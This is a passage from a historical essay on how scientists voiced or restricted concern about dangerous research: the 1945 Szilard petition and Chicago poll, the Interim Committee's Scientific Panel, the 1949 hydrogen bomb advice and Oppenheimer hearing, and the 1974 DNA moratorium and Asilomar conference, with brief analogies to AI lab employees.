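Scientists at Oak Ridge also wrote petitions. On July 13, eighteen of them endorsed Szilard's first version but replaced its final paragraph, as Kirstein describes. They wanted the United States to warn Japan convincingly that it would use a new weapon if Japan refused to surrender, and to share the responsibility for using it with its allies. Another 67 signed a petition, which Gest reproduces from the archives, asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's powers before using it "without restriction". They wrote that the weapon placed "a special moral obligation on the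 government and people of the United States", but they didn't claim such an obligation for themselves as its makers.

Two of their colleagues, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a "counterpetition". They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to share the feelings of people with children fighting in the Pacific. They expected the bomb to become an "everyday implement of war", as other new weapons had. Parker also wrote to Compton on July 16 that using the bomb would win the war impressively and help American diplomats tame the Soviet Union.

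If working on the bomb entitled Szilard to a hearing, Parker and Ballantine were entitled to one too, because they had also worked on it. A president who listened to the bomb's makers would have heard them contradict one another.

### The Chicago poll

Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to take a poll to find out how opinion there was divided. Daniels (1945) explains in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. Each person chose one option and put its number in an envelope. About 250 people received the questions and 150 answered, according to Ptak (2008). Daniels gives the date as Thursday, July 18, although July 18 was a Wednesday.

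| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives. | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use. | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use. | 39 | 26% |
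| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly. | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war. | 3 | 2% |

The result depends on how one counts the 69 people who chose the second option. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, General Groves's deputy, added them in his memoirs to those who chose the first, and concluded that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added them to those who chose the third, and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Gest reports both figures and accepts the second. One could also count everyone who didn't choose the first option, which gives an 85% majority against using the bomb at once with full effect, or combine the first three groups, which gives 87% who would have allowed full use eventually.

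To choose between the first two sums, we need to know what the voters understood by a "military demonstration in Japan". Kirstein writes that it could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a range of targets, including civilian ones. On the loosest reading, the attack on Hiroshima was a military demonstration, since Japan had three days to surrender before the attack on Nagasaki. Some of the 69 would surely have been appalled by that reading, but the contrast with the "experimental" demonstration in the third option suggests that they expected the bomb to hit a target.

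Compton told Nichols on July 24 that the most popular option matched his own preference. A month earlier he had joined Stimson's other scientific advisers in finding no acceptable alternative to direct military use, so he probably had a real attack in mind. Kirstein quotes a similar account from Compton's memoirs, in which Szilard's first version of the petition called for "outright rejection" of the bomb and other scientists made him rewrite it to "approve" its use after a warning. Both parts of this account are wrong, since the first version contained an exception, and in the final one the signers said only that the country might find itself forced to use the bomb.

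The poll has other weaknesses. The section chiefs chose whom to ask, and respondents could not record a second choice. Daniels offered no option that mentioned publishing the surrender terms, which was the central condition of Szilard's petition. Szilard said in a 1960 interview, quoted by Byers, that a demonstration had not been the real issue. He thought that ending a war suddenly by threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as ending it by violence, and that neither would have been necessary if the United States had been willing to negotiate.

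### Why Truman never saw the petition

Szilard wanted to send the petition directly to the White House, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and some would sign only on that condition. On July 19 he gave it to Compton, with the signed copy in a sealed envelope. He asked that only someone authorized to open the president's mail see the names.

Compton passed the papers to Nichols with the Oak Ridge petitions and the poll. Nichols sent them to Groves on July 25 and recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments", partly because this would help control scientists who had political ideas. He also told Groves that the papers generally supported the existing plans, citing the 15% and 46% from the poll. Groves kept them for about a week. On August 1, five days before the first bomb fell, his office delivered them to Stimson's. Harrison put them in a secret file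 there, as Gest recounts.

The following May, Gordon Arneson, the secretary of the Interim Committee, recorded why the papers had not been forwarded to Truman. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the committee's scientific advisers, and that forwarding the papers would have served no useful purpose, particularly since Truman was then out of the country.

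The last reason is weak. Truman was at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, and the War Department could reach people there when it wanted to. Burr includes a long account of the July 16 test that Groves prepared for Stimson at Potsdam on July 18. The first reason is better, since a president at war cannot reopen every decision his staff object to. But the petitioners had asked Truman himself to reconsider, and the men whose plans they were questioning decided that he didn't need to.

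Each of these men had a stake in the answer. Compton had advised using the bomb, and Arneson served the committee that recommended it. According to a memorandum that Byers quotes, Groves had told the under secretary of war in March that flinching from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorized the work. Arneson and Nichols also described the petition in incompatible ways. Arneson made the signers sound unreasonable by writing that they wanted no use of the bomb in the war, while Nichols counted them as broadly in favor of the plans, as if they were satisfied. Anyone who read only these summaries would have missed the condition about surrender terms.

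Even prompt delivery of the petition might have changed little. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if it refused, without mentioning an atomic bomb. Japan did not accept. The declaration arguably met Szilard's first condition, although he had asked for terms "in detail" and it did not say whether Japan could keep its emperor. Burr notes that the draft that reached Truman had promised that it could. If Truman had read the petition, he might at least have asked whether the terms were clear enough.

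### The cost of signing

Szilard had assured his colleagues that they could protest without serious risk. On the same day, July 4, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, asking what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in Washington in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that if Szilard had mentioned secret information, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Groves wrote that he was collecting the facts to prevent "any unjustified action". Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had even refused to discuss a point from their earlier work at Oxford because he now worked for the American government.

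The other signers had less fame to protect them. Officials later drew up lists that classed them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. In his notes to Szilard's final petition, Dannen concludes that the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein finds evidence of continued surveillance but none of a purge. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many could not get a security clearance, and others did not want such work.

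Szilard had said from the start that he mainly wanted to put the scientists' opposition on record, which a petition can do even if its addressee never reads it. But the Army controlled the petition's publication as well as its delivery to the president. When Szilard tried to publish the text after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret again. An intelligence officer told Szilard he assumed Groves didn't want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. Stimson published his influential defense of the bombing in 1947 without mentioning the petition, which, according to Gest, was not released until September 1958.

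The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 could publish their statement. Szilard's signers had to either send their petition through Groves or breach wartime secrecy. They sent it through Groves, and then had no way to find out what had happened to it. Szilard came to regret sending it that way. In his short story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Soviet occupiers prosecute him for his part in the bombing of Hiroshima, and he offers the petition in his defense. The prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

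## Disclaiming competence while giving advice: the Scientific Panel

Szilard and his co-signers had to send their views up through the Army, but four other scientists, whom the secretary of war had appointed as advisers, could write to him directly. On June 16, 1945, they told him that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan. In the next paragraph, they wrote that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

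### The Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945, with Truman's approval, to advise on atomic policy until a permanent body could take over. Its official task, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), was to study wartime controls and later publicity. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as his alternate. The museum lists six other members: the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became secretary of state.

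The members of the committee's Scientific Panel were Arthur Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had developed a way to separate uranium, and Fermi had led the building of the first reactor. All four attended the committee's meeting on May 31, along with General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. At Conant's suggestion, those present agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein sees this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since families would be in the houses. The next day the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and other contractors. *The Interim Committee Report* lists their names. The committee then concluded that the United States should attack as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson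 briefed Truman on June 6.

It is unclear how much Stimson wanted this advice. In Johnson (1990), *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, Arneson, the committee's secretary, said that Stimson "did not ask their opinion about use" because he thought that he and Marshall should advise the president on that themselves. Arneson said much the same in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. But his memorandum of June 6, 1945, lists the choice of target and the attack without warning among the committee's actions. Perhaps Stimson listened to the committee's view but regarded the recommendation as his own. Either way, the committee had taken its position two weeks before the panel gave its written advice.

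### What the panel wrote

*Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) is a very short memorandum that Oppenheimer signed for all four panel members. It begins with two aims. The first use of the bomb should help to bring about a "satisfactory adjustment of our international relations", and the scientists recognized an obligation to their nation to use the weapons to help save American lives. The second aim is a moral premise that already settles much of the question of whether to use the bomb. The Franck Report had included a duty to warn, but the panel accepted a duty to use the bomb if that would save Americans, and did not mention Japanese lives.

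The first numbered paragraph recommends telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before any attack and inviting their suggestions on how it could improve international relations. This is diplomatic advice, and it partly addressed the Franck committee's worry about mistrust.

In the second paragraph, the panel reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons. Others wanted to save American lives by immediate military use, which they believed would also help prevent future wars. The panel felt closer to the second group. It could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

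The clause about a demonstration is partly a judgment about physics, since the panel knew better than Stimson what an explosion would look like from a distance, and partly a guess about how Japan's leaders would react. The other clause does not follow from it. A demonstration that was unlikely to end the war could still be worth trying, because the United States could attack if it failed. To reject one, the panel needed to show that the chance of success was too small to justify drawbacks such as delay, the loss of surprise and the use of a scarce bomb. It estimated neither the chance of success nor the drawbacks. Whether an alternative is "acceptable" also depends on how one weighs the lives at risk, which is a moral judgment.

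The scientists added a disclaimer only after giving their advice. They wrote that they had "no proprietary rights" with regard to "these general aspects of the use of atomic energy". They were among the few citizens who had been able to think carefully about the problems, but they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military ones.

A disclaimer of authority is a statement by an influential person or body that it lacks the competence or the right to decide. The panel disclaimed both. It disclaimed proprietary rights, rejecting the idea that building the bomb entitled scientists to control it. This did not weaken its advice, since an adviser doesn't need the right to decide, but disclaiming special competence did. A structural engineer might tell a town council that she has no special knowledge of its finances but sees no acceptable alternative to a new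 bridge. The council should believe her if she says that the old bridge is unsafe, but it has no reason to take her word that closing the crossing would be worse than the debt. By the panel's own account, Stimson had as little reason to defer to it on whether any alternative to an attack was acceptable.

### What the panel knew about the war

In 1954 Oppenheimer testified that the panel's members "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. He said they did not know whether other means could bring about a surrender, but they had heard that an invasion was inevitable and had this in the back of their minds.

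The military leaders did think that only an invasion could force Japan to surrender unconditionally, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House* (1945). But senior officials were arguing over whether to insist on unconditional surrender. On June 13, three days before the panel reported, Acting Secretary of State Joseph Grew urged Truman to make clear that Japan could keep its emperor, and warned that silence would prolong the war and cause many deaths. Grew had been ambassador to Japan, so he had some of the competence that the panel lacked. He may still have been wrong, since the historian Herbert Bix, whom Burr cites, thinks that Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with such an assurance. The panel compared a demonstration with military use and saw no other option, although better-informed people were debating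 several. It did not discuss surrender terms or the effect of a Soviet attack on Japan.

One of those people sat on the Interim Committee. On June 27, in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) wrote to Stimson that Japan should have a warning two or three days before an attack. ("S-1" was officials' name for the bomb project.) His reasons were that the United States had a position as a "great humanitarian nation" whose people believed in fair play, and that he had a definite feeling the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives on the coast of China after the coming Allied conference. They could explain Russia's position, give some information about atomic power, and pass on any assurances Truman cared to make about the emperor.

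Bard also wrote a disclaimer, but he doubted that anyone in the country, not just himself, could usefully estimate the plan's chances. He concluded that "the only way to find out is to try it out". This was a better response to ignorance than the panel's. If nobody can predict how Japan will respond, that is a reason to try the less destructive course first, provided that little is lost if it fails. Bard thought there was nothing in particular to lose. He did not consider an objection that officers planning the attack might have raised, that a warning would endanger the bomber's crew.

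Bard's dissent had no traceable effect. Harrison forwarded it to Stimson the next day. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard put his case to Truman, who replied that he had already examined the matter thoroughly. Bernstein points out that Bard later denied having such a meeting, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

### Three ways to read the disclaimer

The panel may have meant its last paragraph as modesty, deference or protection from blame. The wording fits all three, but we would expect the panel to have acted differently in each case.

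| Reading | What one would expect of the panel |
|---|---|
| Modesty about its knowledge | It marks which of its claims are doubtful and asks for the facts it lacks. |
| Deference to elected officials | It sets out the options, leaves the choice to them and does not campaign. |
| A way to shed responsibility and keep influence | It goes on giving political advice, tells rivals that scientists should stay out of politics, and points to the disclaimer when people blame it. |

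There is some evidence that the panel was modest. It reported its colleagues' disagreement fairly, and by using phrases like "we can propose" and "we see", it claimed only that its four members had failed to think of something better. But the panel never told Stimson, at least in writing, that it knew almost nothing about Japan's condition. That admission, which came nine years later, would have helped him far more than a general remark about the competence of scientists.

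The panel was answering a question, and none of its members claimed a right to settle it. But the memorandum gave officials little to choose between, since it did not describe the best available demonstration or assess how it might fail. The panel deferred mainly to Stimson and his committee, who were appointed. Truman, the only elected official in the decision-making chain, never heard of the option of a demonstration, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, which summarizes Wellerstein's work.

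What happened next supports the least flattering reading. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) record that in July it considered a request, drafted by Bush and Conant, for a detailed study of future research. On August 17, eight days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* with their opinions on national security as well. They told Stimson that the country's safety could not rest mainly on its scientific skill and depended on making future wars impossible. This was broad political advice from men who had disclaimed competence in politics two months earlier. They did hold back a little by leaving out a sentence Lawrence had proposed about stockpiling weapons and retaining supremacy, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight*.

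Teller's later account of why he refused to circulate Szilard's petition is doubtful. If it is true, Oppenheimer also appealed to the limits of scientists' competence to keep the petition out of Los Alamos, while advising the government himself. He could have defended this by saying that the government had asked for his opinion but not Szilard's.

Oppenheimer did not later use the disclaimer to avoid blame. In a 1947 lecture he said that physicists had "known sin", which someone trying to pass the blame to politicians would be unlikely to say. The disclaimer therefore seems to have expressed deference about who should decide and a modesty too vague to be of much use, and the record does not show that the panel set out to escape responsibility.

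But officials could use the panel's recommendation and ignore its caveat. Arneson defended the decision not to forward Szilard's petition partly by arguing that scientists had already expressed their views through the panel. Stimson (1947) quoted the panel's finding that there was no acceptable alternative when he justified the attacks to the public in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. People who disclaim competence do not control how much weight others give their advice, and the surest way to limit that weight is to leave out the conclusions they are not competent to reach. The heads of frontier labs who say that people like them should not decide the future of AI have the same problem.

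### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

Four years later two members of the panel, Oppenheimer and Fermi, gave moral advice without any disclaimer. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency now running the American bomb program, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, known as the "super", would use an ordinary atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which met on October 29 and 30, 1949. It first heard from the counselor of the State Department, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other officers, so its members knew much more about policy than the panel had in 1945.

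The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported some nuclear weapons work, asking for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. It gave an imaginative and concerted effort to build the super a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Once designers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion larger by adding deuterium, which was cheap, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power. Estimates of the damage ran to hundreds of square miles. Nobody could confine such an explosion to a military target, and the committee concluded that using the super would carry the "policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

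All eight members present agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. They differed over how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment. They wrote that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, that the super "might become a weapon of genocide", and that it "should never be produced". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reply. Conant, who had proposed the workers' houses as a target in 1945, now objected to a weapon whose use would mean a decision "to slaughter a vast number of civilians".

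The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, used stronger moral language but asked for a weaker commitment. They called the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and held that nobody could justify using it on any ethical ground that recognized the individuality and dignity of people in an enemy country. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting the program would be wrong, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build such weapons. But they made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. That condition is a little odd for a weapon they considered evil, though people can think a weapon evil and still fear that their country will be the only one without it.

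These scientists handled the limits of their expertise better in 1949 than the panel had in 1945. Oppenheimer explained in his covering letter that the members' recommendations on the super were attached to the report "but not a part of it", so a reader could judge the physics and the ethics separately. The members also gave their moral reasons, which anyone could examine, whereas the 1945 panel had expressed its moral judgment only through the word "acceptable". The 1949 members also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement.

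Oppenheimer and Fermi no longer thought that such questions lay outside their competence because they had spent four more years advising on policy, the country was at peace, and they thought this weapon was different in kind. Disagreement probably mattered too, since advisers who want to stop a program have to explain why. Those who endorse what officials already intend can leave their values unstated, because nobody asks them to defend the conclusion.

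The Commission usually took full responsibility for decisions about new weapons. This time, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, well within the committee's five years, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used fusion in August 1953. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the episode in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and found the committee's advice basically correct.

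Truman was entitled to overrule his advisers, and they had never claimed otherwise.

### The 1954 hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Kenneth Nichols, who had sent Szilard's petition on to Groves in 1945, was now the Commission's general manager and signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past associations with Communists, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, on moral grounds among others, and of continuing to do so after Truman's decision.

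A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints part of the cross-examination by Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, who used the 1949 committee's moral advice as evidence about Oppenheimer's reliability. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb read him the sentence that a super bomb should never be produced and asked whether it opposed only a crash program. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program."

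Fermi and Rabi, who wrote the minority statement, both testified. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) heads their testimony with lines from the statement. Fermi said he had thought one should try to outlaw the weapon "before it was born". Rabi told the board that Oppenheimer was a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". Officials who dislike an adviser's opinions can stop asking for them, but taking away his clearance over those opinions also warns future advisers.

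Two of the three board members found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed in June by four votes to one. The majority based its opinion on his character and associations, and stated that he had been entitled to his view of the hydrogen bomb. The historian Priscilla McMillan, quoted in FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, argues that the case "undermined respect for independent scientific thinking" when the country badly needed it.

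Nobody seems to have objected that the panel's 1945 memorandum went beyond the scientists' expertise, even in the recommendation that officials weakened. The memorandum recommended using the bomb and consulting the allies, and the second recommendation was no closer to physics than the first. On June 21 the Interim Committee endorsed the attack, as it had three weeks earlier. According to Burr and Atomic Archive, it reduced the consultation to a suggestion that Truman tell Stalin about the new weapon at their coming meeting.

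But officials treated one another much the same way. Bard was not a scientist, and his advice had no more effect than the Franck Report. In 1949 the Commission asked for the committee's opinion and passed it on to the president, and the Commission's own chairman opposed an all-out program. Only Oppenheimer was punished, more than four years later and under another president. Conant, Fermi and Rabi had signed statements at least as strong as his and kept their standing, and Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee. Oppenheimer's opinions hurt him because he also had a political past that his enemies could use and more influence than they wanted him to have.

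## Restricting one's own research: the moratorium of 1974 and Asilomar

Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, unlike the physicists of 1945, could start by restricting their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, gave up an experiment his laboratory had begun to prepare, and within three years he was asking others to stop as well.

### The experiment Berg gave up

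Berg studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. He wanted to use it to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to move genes the other way, by joining SV40's DNA to a plasmid and letting *E. coli* copy it. In June 1971 she described this plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that his laboratory was about to put the genes of a tumor virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later described the moment as a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson.

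The danger was far from certain. Several million people had received early polio vaccine that contained SV40, and the information available by 1973 suggested no change in their cancer rates. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) says that Berg at first saw no real danger and hoped the work would help to explain cancer. But he consulted colleagues, including the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and suspended the work that winter.

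Mertz had also told Berg that she would not go on. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and used it to combine SV40 with her plasmid. Putting the combined DNA into bacteria might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed it in a steam sterilizer. She later said that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery would benefit it.

Neither of them needed permission to stop, but their stopping did little to hold back anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco cloned plasmid DNA without using a tumor virus. That summer they cloned toad DNA with another of Berg's students, who had not told Berg about the experiment. Berg was upset at losing the lead. A scientist who stops alone may lose the lead without preventing the experiment that worried him, which is a good reason to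 seek a common halt.

### From a conference vote to a public letter

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting in New Hampshire, about his work with Cohen. They had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. One listener exclaimed that it was now possible to combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards, and the chairs found time for a short one on the last morning.

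Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH, was one of the chairs. In her opening remarks, which appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing record *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), she told her colleagues that "because we are doing these experiments" they were responsible for the safety of laboratory staff and the public. Singer's audience could still choose how to do the work, or whether to do it, whereas Szilard had written on behalf of people who could no longer control what they had made.

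Those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, a body of elected scientists that advises the government, and to its Institute of Medicine, and agreed to publish the letter. Singer and her co-chair, Dieter Soll of Yale, wrote in their draft that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public (Singer and Soll, 1973). The version that *Science* printed in September was more cautious, warning that some hybrids "may prove hazardous". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend actions or guidelines if necessary, but did not propose a halt. The Spectator (1973) reported that Ed Ziff, one of the Cambridge researchers, also took care to describe the risks as hypothetical.

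The Academy asked Singer who should lead the committee. She suggested Berg, which returned the problem to the molecular biologists who had raised it. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumor-virus experiment Berg had given up. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg recalling that when he asked such callers about the hazards, he found they had not thought about them at all.

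Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 17, 1974. They were David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

No plasmid expert attended. Cohen learned this the next day, feared that the group's advice would mainly affect his own field, and threatened to publish a rival letter. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness also signed, bringing the number of signatories to eleven.

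The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want the statement to look like a private letter, so in late May the group became an official committee of the Academy, more than a month after it had met and chosen its main recommendations. The Academy's reviewers shifted the text's emphasis from the signers' own sacrifice to an appeal to all scientists. Handler had asked Berg to look into the problem, so the group had a mandate to advise, but nobody had given it authority over other people's laboratories.

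### Which experiments stopped

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the eleven signers asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain did not already have, or that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
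- **Type 2:** linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

Mertz's abandoned experiment belonged to the second type. The signers asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join animal DNA to plasmids, as in the toad experiment, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumor viruses. They did not ask for a halt to this work or to most other recombinant DNA research. They wanted the moratorium to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

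Some scientists did more than the signers asked. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped his Type 1 work and sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Others resented the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained of its pompous tone. He was particularly annoyed because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version, making the request seem to ban research he had been doing for years.

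The National Library of Medicine states that scientists universally observed the moratorium, as does Grace (2015) in *The Asilomar Conference*. Nobody inspected laboratories, however, so the claim rests on the absence of any known breach. The signers had no power to punish violators. In France, the government's research funding agency imposed a similar halt when it reviewed grants that summer, so French scientists also had their funding to consider.

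In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. This did not break the moratorium, which covered only experiments, but it gave two of the signers' institutions a financial interest in the work resuming. Yi describes a Stanford official's memorandum about how it would look for the university to seek a patent while its scientists were telling others to "go slow". Cohen replied to critics that he would not profit personally.

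### How the Asilomar meeting worked

The meeting's organizing committee consisted of Berg, Baltimore, Roblin, Singer and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* explains that the committee invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, people the session chairs had chosen, and experts who could help assess the hazards. Berg approved the final list. The committee counted 155 participants, including 21 from the press, while Distillations puts the number of scientists at more than 140. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

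Three working groups were to draft recommendations before the meeting, one on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from animals and other complex organisms. Most members worked in the fields they were assessing. The plasmid group proposed a detailed, strict system. The animal virus group arrived without a draft, wrote one the night before the meeting, and recommended little more than the existing federal precautions for tumor viruses. One of its members, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, wrote a dissent calling for safer carriers first, and the group partly accepted his view the next day.

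Baltimore opened the conference on Monday, February 24, by warning the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. By Tuesday they were quarreling. Anderson asked the plasmid group which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience with them. Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's general restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

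On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin explained that scientists might have to pay damages if their work injured someone, and that a federal agency for workplace safety might claim control over their laboratories. Berg later recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson thinks the lawyers made the scientists more determined to agree and show that they could finish what they had begun.

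The organizers stayed up that night to write a provisional statement, and participants received copies on Thursday morning, with the meeting due to end at noon. Berg wanted to avoid formal votes on each paragraph, but Brenner asked for a show of hands on a short proposition that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that the pause was over. A large majority agreed.

The participants then spent hours arguing over wording and levels of risk. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that the text had changed during the morning and he could not support it without seeing the wording. Observers counted four or five votes against. Watson, Lederberg and Cohen cast three of them, and Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said they had also voted against it. Anderson voted in favor, though he said years later that he had not had time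 to consider all the issues.

The near-unanimous vote therefore shows less agreement on the details than it might seem to. Afterward the organizers rewrote the statement to reflect the votes and the comments participants sent in. They also dropped a section that participants had never discussed at the meeting, and sent the Academy an outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

Watson and Lederberg voted no for different reasons. Watson objected that nobody could measure the risks, and he regretted having signed the letter. The proposed classes of risk did rest largely on guesswork, but scientists who cannot measure a risk also cannot know that it is small. Lederberg, whose advice had helped persuade Berg to suspend his own experiment, feared that provisional recommendations would turn into legislation. He had reason to, because a federal advisory committee adopted the provisional statement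 the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson writes that nobody substantially relaxed the conference's terms until the end of 1978.

### Matching precautions to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is the final text. Its main rule is that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment as closely as possible. It sets out four levels of containment, each of which includes the laboratory precautions of the levels below it.

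| Risk | Experiments | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal. | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests that it will not be much more harmful or resist treatment. | No sucking of liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
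| Moderate | The organism might have a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem. | Gloves, safety cabinets for transfers, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows inward | Ones that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe. | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in the laboratory |

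The last column describes biological containment, which Brenner promoted at the meeting. Gloves and airlocks keep bacteria in but fail if someone is careless. Biological containment uses bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA must also be unable to spread to other hosts. A group of scientists at Asilomar worked late into Tuesday night to design a safer virus for carrying the DNA.

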